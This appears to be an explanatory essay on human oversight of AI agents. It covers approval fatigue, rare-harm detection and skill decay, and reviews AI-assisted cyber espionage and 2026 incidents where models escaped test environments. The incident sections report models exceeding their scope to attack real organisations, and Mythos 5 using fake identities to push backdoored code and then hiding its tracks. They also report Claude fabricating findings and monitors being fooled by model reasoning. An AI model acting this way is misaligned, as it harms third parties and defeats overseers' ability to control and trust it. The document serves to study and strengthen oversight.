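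An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, if the software escalates 88 per cent of routine actions, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the attack a 40 per cent chance of success. If it escalates 26 per cent, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions.

These percentages come from simulated reviewers with an assumed fatigue curve, and the paper states that the result follows directly from that curve. The model also leaves out rest, so its reviewer never recovers. It still makes the argument precise and shows that the best number of requests depends on a capacity that nobody has measured for this kind of work.

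The model's least realistic assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches every dangerous action. Anthropic's testers caught about 17 per cent early on. Suppose an agent attempts 100 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the reviewer sees them all. If the reviewer catches 17 per cent of the first five dangerous actions and 5 per cent of the rest, about 1.1 of the ten are stopped. If software instead selects 20 actions for review, including eight of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer catches 17 per cent of those eight, about 1.4 are stopped. Sending fewer requests helps, but better detection would help more in this example, since a reviewer who caught 60 per cent of the eight would stop 4.8.

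### Whether fewer requests make people more careful

In the permission experiment described earlier, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, one group caught about 60 per cent of overreaching requests. That group answered only 18 requests, all in plain language, and seven of them were overreaching. Approval fatigue arises under nearly the opposite conditions.

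The experiment also had two groups that received fewer requests. In one, an AI model approved eight harmless or necessary actions and left ten for the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. These participants refused 53.9 per cent of the overreaching actions. In the other, participants wrote their own rules first and then received an average of 10.9 requests. They refused 33.2 per cent of the overreaching actions they saw. A shorter queue was not enough to make people careful, or both groups would have refused more than the people who answered all 18.

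Selection explains part of the difference in the last group. People who had banned a kind of action in advance never saw requests for it, so those who did see them were the more permissive participants. But even if every automatic block counts as a refusal, the group stopped only 39.6 per cent of the overreaching actions. Some participants also joined this group later, without random assignment, so the group may have differed from the others from the start. People who have just written rules may also feel that the system is already protecting them, though the experiment did not test this.

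Eighteen requests may be too few for fatigue to matter, so the experiment does not rule out that fewer requests would help someone who faces hundreds. But it does show that people can approve more of the bad requests when they receive fewer in total. An organisation that cuts the number of requests should therefore measure the catch rate again rather than assume it has improved.

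## How oversight weakens as people do less of the work

Approval fatigue can set in within a single session. Oversight also weakens over months, as an organisation hands more of its work and decisions to agents. Reviewers then have less time for each action, see harmful ones more rarely, have less reason to make an effort, and get less practice at the work they are judging. These problems tend to occur together but need different remedies. For example, hiring more reviewers allows more time for each action but doesn't maintain their skills.

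### Less time for each action

If the office manager spent an entire eight-hour day reviewing an agent that takes 600 actions a day, each action would get 48 seconds. Ten such agents would take 6,000 actions a day, leaving 4.8 seconds for each. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took about 33 seconds per decision with the most informative screen. At that pace, one person can judge about 870 actions a day, or 14 per cent of the 6,000, and judging them all would take seven people.

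Suppose the manager judges 870 actions properly and approves the rest without scrutiny. If the harmful actions are spread evenly, the manager properly judges only 14 per cent of them. Even with the 76 per cent catch rate from that experiment, the manager would stop about 11 per cent of the harmful actions.

The figure of 870 is probably optimistic, because few people can make careful judgements for eight hours. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, report that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and assess fewer than 100 images a day, which takes at most two and a half hours. An approver who kept to the same limit would judge about 270 actions, less than 5 per cent of 6,000. Airport baggage screeners spend only 3 to 5 seconds per bag, but they are looking for familiar shapes, whereas an approver may need to find out where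 the rows in a spreadsheet came from, which nobody can do in 4.8 seconds.

Grouping actions for approval saves less time than it seems to. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 68 per cent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Groups of ten would turn 6,000 actions into 600 requests and give the approver 48 seconds for each, but that is still 4.8 seconds per action. Grouping helps when the approver can judge the combined result, such as a list of changed files, without reviewing each step.

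An agent's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much review it needs. The same paper describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 29.6 per cent of its work and the other 39.2 per cent, about a third more.

### Harm becomes rarer

As an agent becomes more reliable, fewer of its requests are harmful, and people tend to miss a larger share of those that are. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for a target. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. People who rarely find a target seem to stop looking sooner and to want more evidence before reporting one.

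Some of the misses are slips. Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to look for tools among pictures of toys, birds and clothing. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and for this group the rise in misses was small enough to be due to chance. They had often noticed the tool just after answering "absent" out of habit. An approver with the same habit could benefit from an undo button and a short delay between clicking "approve" and the action. Making people wait before they answer is less promising. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which it did not eliminate the effect, in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

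Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found a large difference in radiology as well, although Fleck and Mitroff had expected such slips to matter less there because people take their time. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work, so slowly that only about 1 per cent of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one session and missed 12 per cent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to someone who expected them.

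The radiologists knew the second session was an experiment, so the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. But Evans and colleagues point out that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the radiologists thought they were looking at real patients.

A similar pattern appears in identity document checks. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites an experiment in which people compared pairs of faces to spot mismatches.

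| Task | Missed when half of the cases were targets | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Targets in cluttered images | 7% | 30% (1% of cases) |
| Tools among other objects | 10% | 31% (2% of cases) |
| The same, with a key to correct the last answer | 4% | 10% (2% of cases) |
| Cancers in mammograms | 12% | 30% (about 1% of cases) |
| Faces that do not match | 25% | Nearly 50% (10% of cases) |

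A reviewer with a good average catch rate can still be poor at catching the rarest kinds of harm. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who reliably catches risky deletions could miss a request that redirects the backups if they have hardly ever seen one.

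*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* did not find the effect, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy. All of these experiments used pictures, so the size of the effect for written approval requests is uncertain.

Adding reviewers may not help, because rarity biases them all in the same direction. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1 per cent of them, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more. If each person is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

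*p³ + 3p²(1 − p)*

If *p* is 0.7, the majority vote has a higher chance of being right, 0.78. If *p* is 0.4, the chance is lower, 0.35, because voting makes the more common answer more likely, and here that answer is wrong. Letting any single reviewer refuse an action would catch more harm than a vote, but it would also block a safe action whenever any reviewer raised a false alarm.

Becker and colleagues list several other remedies that failed, such as showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Making targets more common did work. When the researchers scattered 50 known targets, with feedback, among 250 ordinary images, people found more of the real targets, but the benefit depended on how closely the known targets resembled the real ones. Seeded tests, which place known bad requests among real ones, might therefore keep reviewers alert to the kinds of harm the tests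 contain but do little for other kinds.

### Better tools get less effort

People also have less reason to check a tool that is usually right. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out the applicants who were good at mathematics. He checked their answers against the applicants' real test scores. Some recruiters worked alone. Others received recommendations from a tool they knew was right about 75 per cent of the time, 85 per cent of the time or almost always.

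| | No AI | 75% tool | 85% tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% |
| Time per application | 20 s | 30 s | 19 s |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% |
| Score out of 10, counting confidence | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 |

Recruiters with the weaker tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one. They opened about as many sections of each application, so the extra effort shows only in the time. Recruiters with the better tool were not noticeably quicker than those who worked alone, so the gap arose because the weaker tool slowed people down, perhaps because they disagreed with it more often and stopped to work out whether they or the tool was right.

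The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions between the two tools could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker tool did better on the scale that also counts confidence, and that difference is borderline significant. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is too strong. Recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with none, though that difference could also be due to chance. Ethan Mollick, in a passage quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), says they made worse decisions.

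A recruiter who followed every recommendation from the better tool would have been correct about 85 per cent of the time. The recruiters were correct only 74 per cent of the time because they rejected a lot of good advice. The experiment is decent evidence that people work less hard with a better tool, but it doesn't give companies a reason to buy a worse one.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much less checking is sensible as a tool improves, using the example of a draft written by AI. Let *q* be the chance that the draft contains an error, *κ* the average time needed to find an error that is there, *R* the time needed to repair it, and *c* the time it costs later if nobody finds it. The best checking time is

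*V = κ ln(q / q†)*, where *q† = κ / (c − R)*

Suppose finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10, and missing it means losing 600. Then the person should check for about 12 minutes if one draft in ten is wrong, for less than a minute if one in a hundred is wrong, and not at all if the error rate is below *q†*, which is 0.85 per cent here.

In this model, errors get through in 0.85 per cent of drafts however good the tool becomes, until it is good enough to use without checking. Until then, a better tool saves time but doesn't make the finished work more reliable. If the company uses the saved time to produce more drafts, more errors get through. About five get through each day at 600 drafts and about 51 at 6,000, even though everyone checks as much as they should.

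The model predicts that people who trust the tool too much do worse. If at least one draft in twelve is wrong, someone who believes the tool makes a tenth of its actual errors saves about 12 minutes per draft, but loses about 34 minutes once the missed errors are counted. The saving is visible immediately and the loss often falls on somebody else, so the reviewer and their manager may not notice that the trust is misplaced. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer, which checked far fewer figures and let more errors through when it was given an error rate ten times too low. The model has not been tested this way on people.

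### Skills fade without practice

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes a problem that more time and effort cannot solve. Designers automate the work they can and leave people to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that people maintain by doing the work, so operators become less prepared as the system does more of it. The cases left to them are also often the hardest.

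*Looks Fine to Me* suggests that approvers need these skills even if they never take over the work, since the advanced programmers did better on hidden defects. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who learn a job with an agent's help may never acquire the skills. A company could then have experienced approvers for some years but find nobody to replace them when they leave.

Some of the best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight such growths. They compared examinations that doctors carried out without the AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one growth fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

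The study was observational and compared two periods, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. It also cannot separate lost skill from a change of habit. Doctors used to highlights may search less actively when there are none, and might recover quickly once they noticed. The study also measured how well doctors worked alone, which is related to, but not the same as, how well they would catch the AI's mistakes.

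Automation can be worthwhile even if people lose some skill. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* notes that autopilots have made flying safer, although pilots may cross-check their information less often when they use automation. A company that wants to keep its approvers capable could have them do some of the work by hand. The office manager, for instance, could review the subscriptions without the agent once or twice a year. That would take time, but it would show which services the company depends on.

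### From approving to interrupting

People who approve fewer actions individually may still oversee the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

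Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but part of the rise may come from auto-approval itself. A user who receives an approval prompt can stop the agent by refusing, but with auto-approval on, the user has to interrupt it instead. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks that need more correction.

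The figures also measure interruptions per turn, and a turn can contain any number of actions. If a new user's turns contain ten actions each and an experienced user's contain thirty, interruptions fall from 0.5 to 0.3 per hundred actions even though the rate per turn almost doubles.

Whether more interruptions mean better oversight depends partly on why people interrupt. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had already received enough help. Preventing a dangerous action is not among the common reasons. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the study did not measure how much, so it does not show what share of harmful actions people catch.

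Interventions can also become less frequent as an agent's work improves. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. So the number of interventions, like the approval rate, is by itself a poor measure of the quality of oversight.

An interruption also has to come in time. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. A user who checks the screen every few minutes can stop an agent that has spent a while on the wrong approach, but could not have stopped the one that deleted a production database in nine seconds. More frequent interruptions are a good sign that people are steering the work, but they offer little protection against fast, irreversible harm.

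The agent can also stop to ask a question. Claude Code does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupt it. These questions are useful, but the agent decides when to ask them, so they are not a gate. They may also have to make up for a lack of human attention. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifier used to produce them sometimes detected a person who was not there.

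### When fewer decisions are enough

Giving people fewer decisions can improve oversight if they have more time and information for each one and each carries more weight. Suppose ten of the company's 6,000 daily actions are harmful. Software sends 300 actions to the office manager for review, including eight of the harmful ones, and lets the rest run.

| | Manager sees every action | Manager sees selected actions |
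|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 6,000 | 300 |
| Time available for each | 4.8 s | 96 s |
| Share that are harmful | 0.17% | 2.7% |
| Harmful actions the manager never sees | 0 | 2 |

The manager now has time to judge every request, and harmful ones are 16 times as common among them. Two harmful actions, however, go ahead unseen. The selection stops more harm overall if it raises the manager's catch rate by more than a quarter, for example from 20 per cent to above 25. That seems likely when the manager would otherwise have 4.8 seconds per request, but the company would have to measure it. The advantage disappears if the company adds agents until the queue is full again.

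People can get less information when they make fewer decisions. The company could replace 14 cancellation requests with a single request to "clean up unused subscriptions". The manager would then decide once, knowing less about each service than before. The backup service needs its own request, including the vendor's warning about stored files.

A decision has weight if it determines much of what the agent can do next. Refusing to let the agent submit one cancellation form has little weight, because the agent can still e-mail the vendor. Removing its access to every account that stores company data has much more, because that also applies to later requests and to methods nobody has thought of.

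The number of actions that need this treatment may be manageable. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions in Anthropic's sample of customers' agents appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, 6,000 actions would include about 50 irreversible ones, and one person could spend ten minutes on each. But the 0.8 per cent figure is an AI model's estimate, and almost half of the sample was software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo. A company whose agents mainly send payments or e-mails would have many more irreversible actions, and might need to limit them to the number its reviewers can judge in a day.

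## Cyber operations: approvals between phases, and limits set before the start

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which people made only a few decisions, but each determined how far an intrusion would go. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter announcement.

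Anthropic puts the human share of the total effort at 10 to 20 per cent, but the human share of the time seems to have been smaller. In one example, an operator spent 2 to 10 minutes on a review while the agent worked for 1 to 4 hours. In another, the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes and the agent 2 to 6 hours. If the shorter reviews went with the shorter runs, people accounted for about 3 to 5 per cent of the time in these examples.

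### What the operators approved

The operators chose a target, and the agent then worked alone until it had findings for them to review. Anthropic names three later decisions: whether to move from reconnaissance (studying the target's systems) to exploitation (breaking in), whether to use stolen credentials such as passwords to reach more systems, and what data to take and keep.

| Decision | What a refusal could have prevented | What had already happened |
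|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | The whole operation against that organisation | Nothing |
| Move from reconnaissance to exploitation | The break-in | The agent had studied the systems and tested their weaknesses |
| Use stolen credentials | Access to further systems | The agent had broken in and collected the credentials |
| Choose what data to take | The loss of some or all of the data | The agent had searched the data and sorted it by value |

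It is unclear whether anything would have stopped the agent if a human had refused approval. Anthropic calls these points "authorization gates", but it also describes the attackers' software as moving through the phases autonomously. The software may have blocked the agent until a human approved, or the agent may only have been following instructions to wait.

The operator's decision about the data may also have come too late. In Anthropic's example, the agent downloaded the results to a "local system" before the operator approved the final selection. If that system was inside the victim's network, a refusal could have kept the data there. If it belonged to the attackers, the victim had already lost the data. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of attack techniques, places the approval before the data left, which fits a system inside the victim's network.

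The operators could not see the work clearly because they relied on the agent's own reports. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic says the operators therefore had to validate every result carefully. It is hard to validate several hours of work in ten minutes, so they may have checked only the most important claims or spent more time than the examples show.

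Approval fatigue was probably a minor problem. Even if each of the 30 organisations counts as a separate campaign with six decisions, the operators would have made 180 decisions, and a user of a coding agent can face that many approval requests in one session. Anthropic does not report how often the operators refused, so it is unknown whether they judged independently.

None of these approvals protected the victims, and none would have even if they had passed all four tests, because the operators wanted the break-ins to succeed. An operator might refuse to continue because the target had little value, the credentials looked false or the next step risked discovery. Each refusal would have constrained the agent, and some would have spared an organisation by accident. Readers can therefore learn little about safety from the number of human decision points unless they know whose losses the approver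 is trying to prevent.

Anthropic intervened on the victims' behalf from outside the operation. Over a ten-day investigation, it banned the attackers' accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. The operators could not override a ban, but some of the intrusions had succeeded before the bans.

### Doubts about the report

Anthropic published no network addresses, code samples or other technical traces that defenders could compare with their own records. Critics objected to this, and asked why a Chinese state group would use an American company's product when Chinese models were available. The group may have wanted the most capable tool and accepted the risk of discovery, but outsiders cannot check this. MITRE attributes the campaign more cautiously to an actor with a "likely China nexus". Its entry closely follows Anthropic's account, so it adds little independent confirmation.

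The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its announcement, which had claimed "thousands of requests per second". The agent had made thousands of requests, often several per second. The estimate of AI's share of the work rests partly on the speed and volume of requests, but several requests a second is still too fast for a person typing commands, so the correction does not change the main conclusion.

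The exact human share is less certain because Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude. If they planned, checked results or broke into systems with other tools, that work would be missing from the estimate and the true human share would be higher. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence, which the report recommends, so it has an interest in presenting the threat as serious.

### Closed tests with an open connection

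The people in charge of an authorised security test want to protect outsiders. They have to do much of this before the agent starts, because a test can run for many hours without anyone approving individual actions.

A common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to find a secret piece of data on a fictional company's computers. Testers often switch off the filters that normally block misuse to learn what the model can do. This is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems.

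In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January.

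One outside partner, Irregular, had built all four exercises. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also describes the access as unintentional.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It did this in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
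- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

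Nobody had the chance to refuse any of these actions. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the connection was open. Two of the first three victims had not noticed the activity when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

Reviewing the records afterwards was slow and incomplete. Anthropic found the January incident only in August, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. The review found no other incident of similar severity, but such reviews can only find harm after it has happened.

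In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything they reached was simulated. In September, it concluded that the models had dismissed considerable evidence that some of it was real and had acted recklessly to complete their tasks. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

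### A test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own in July 2026. Its testers had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

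In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, to approve the code. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it.

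The human checkpoint that worked was therefore outside AISI's test. The code could not enter the project without approval, the maintainer could inspect the proposed change directly, and the fake supporters did not sway the maintainer. But the agent kept trying after the refusal. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several outcomes depended on people's vigilance rather than on a reliable technical barrier.

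The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI's staff learned of them on the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. They started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines.

### Scope, isolation and live monitoring

Setting the scope means deciding which systems the agent may touch and what it may do there. Anthropic's prompts did not limit where the models could look for the flag. AISI did not tell its agents to avoid deceiving people. In some AISI runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding the intended limits.

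A written scope would probably have helped with some models. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. Mythos 5 was harder to deter. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. For the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the figure was about 30 per cent.

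AISI's own experiments support this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Because the scope is an instruction, it needs a gate to enforce it.

Network isolation is such a gate, because a model cannot attack a company it cannot reach, whatever it believes about the company. But someone has to check that the isolation works. Anthropic and Irregular relied on a configuration that left the connection open, and nobody tested it thoroughly enough to notice. Even a correct configuration is not always enough, since OpenAI's models got out of a properly closed environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

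AISI had allowed internet access as a deliberate trade-off. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. An organisation that approves a test environment should therefore review the approval whenever it tests a more capable model.

Live monitoring gives people a chance to stop a run before it finishes. Anthropic tested its current monitors against the first three incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and the automated reviewer from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. Another set of monitors, which examines a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. A human approver who relies on the agent's account instead of network records can be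 misled in the same way.

### What Anthropic and AISI changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new rules for its own tests and for outside organisations that test its unreleased models without the usual filters. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its work, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

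| Decision | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every prompt states the permitted targets, actions and networks | Staff check that the task is correctly specified and solvable as intended |
| Network isolation | No internet access by default, with a check before every evaluation | Staff must justify internet access, with finer controls on what agents can reach |
| Live monitoring | A monitor alerts a person and ends a run that leaves its scope | A monitor flags or blocks actions outside the scope during the run |

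Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if a model finds an open connection. "You do not have internet access" is a claim about the environment. It was false in the four incidents, and it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

Outside testers should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task often looks for a solution outside the exercise. Before the real runs, they should disable internet access and have the model try to escape the environment under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

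The organisations reported these improvements themselves. METR, an independent AI evaluator, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. AISI (2026) has since adopted the stricter principle that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and to give agents short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly.

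Short-lived credentials are useful even if nobody is watching. If an agent's password expires after 30 minutes, the agent loses access unless someone renews it. The agent may still do a lot of damage in those 30 minutes, and the protection disappears if software renews the password automatically. The guidance covers only test environments, not what an agent may do when it defends a company's live systems.

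### Isolating a machine before anyone approves

When defending a live network, however, waiting for approval can help the intruder. Security software can cut a machine off from the network when it detects signs that an intruder controls it. If an analyst has to approve this first, the intruder can use the delay to reach other machines.

The 2026 incidents give a rough idea of the times involved. AISI needed up to an hour to contain its agents, although its staff began investigating within minutes. The malicious package on PyPI was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, an average of one every four minutes. This is not a measurement of how fast an intruder spreads inside a company, since those systems downloaded the package themselves. But if an intruder did spread at that steady pace, the damage would be:

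**machines reached = (time to detect + time to approve + time to isolate) ÷ time per machine**

Suppose detection takes seven minutes, approval 20 and isolation one, and an intruder reaches another machine every four minutes. The intruder reaches seven machines before isolation is complete, or two if there is no wait for approval. If the alarm comes at night and the analyst answers after six hours, the intruder reaches 92.

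Faster approval helps much less when detection is slow. AISI's agents had been acting out of bounds for about three days before the alert, so instant containment would have shortened the episode by an hour at most. An organisation in that position should improve its monitoring first.

Pre-authorised containment removes the wait for approval. The security team sets a standing rule for which alarms allow software to isolate which machines. When such an alarm occurs, the software isolates the machine immediately and notifies an analyst, who either reconnects it or keeps it isolated during the investigation.

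This works best for measures that people can reverse. Cutting a network connection leaves the machine's files in place, and an analyst can restore a suspended account. Wiping a machine or deleting an account may destroy data and evidence, so those decisions should still wait for a person's approval. A review afterwards can still change the outcome of a reversible measure, but it can't recover the working time lost in between.

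Whether to isolate without asking depends on how often the alarm is right and what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *L* the extra damage an intruder would do while the software waited for approval, and *C* the cost of isolating a healthy machine until an analyst reconnects it. Immediate isolation is worthwhile when:

*p × L > (1 − p) × C*

Suppose waiting would allow £20,000 of extra damage. If wrongly isolating an employee's laptop costs £50, immediate isolation pays off even if only one alarm in 400 is real. For the server that takes customers' payments, where wrongful isolation might cost £30,000, more than 60 per cent of alarms must be real for immediate isolation to pay off. The company should therefore pre-authorise isolation for laptops. For the payment server, it could require approval or choose a milder automatic step, such as blocking connections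 to unfamiliar addresses.

The calculation assumes somebody is available to correct mistakes. If a false alarm disconnects the server on Friday evening and nobody reviews it until Monday, *C* is far higher than £30,000. An intruder could also trigger false alarms to make a company disconnect its own machines. A cap on how many machines the software can isolate without approval would limit this, but it would also slow the response to a real attack that spreads widely.

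Anthropic's new classifier for its own tests follows the same pattern. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm means little more than repeating a run, so Anthropic can make the classifier sensitive. PyPI's security systems also removed the malicious package automatically, which ended the exposure before anyone at Anthropic knew about it.

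If an AI agent handles containment, its account should have permission to isolate a machine but not to wipe it. A person should also have to approve reconnecting the machine, because an intruder might otherwise trick the agent into doing it.

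## Trading: warnings that can be clicked through, hard limits and halts

Trading firms also have to decide in advance when software should act without asking, because it can send thousands of orders before anyone has read a warning. The best-documented failures predate AI agents, but they also involved a few people overseeing fast software. Regulators have reconstructed some of them almost minute by minute, which shows what each checkpoint stopped.

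### A $58 million sale that became $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London arm meant to sell a $58 million basket (a group of shares traded together) of European shares. The order system let traders set a basket's size either in dollars or in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created 349 orders worth $444 billion in total.

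Two British regulators later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) follow the order through each of Citigroup's controls.

The trader did check the size. The field they looked at normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price, but a data feed was down and the software used a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

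At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks, which the trader could not override, and the rest were soft. The trader could have stopped the basket by clicking "Cancel all", but clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list. The only warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom and, because of the missing data, contained no figure.

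A final screen then asked the trader to confirm 291 orders worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The screen was short and correct, so the trader did not lack information, but may have become habituated to warnings. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader at the firm had said that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Citigroup's internal auditors had also reported that year that nobody monitored whether overrides of the system's soft blocks were appropriate.

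### What each control removed

| Control | Value removed | Value left | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order system | $248bn | $196bn | Software |
| Soft warnings | None | $196bn | The trader overrode them |
| Final confirmation | None | $196bn | The trader clicked "OK" |
| Rejections on entry to the trading system | $7bn | $189bn | Software |
| Suspensions during trading | $163bn | About $25bn | Software |
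| Monitoring by other staff | None | About $25bn | Nobody escalated the alerts |
| Cancellation | Everything unsold | None | The trader |

The firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the order was cancelled. It lost $48 million, and an index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales.

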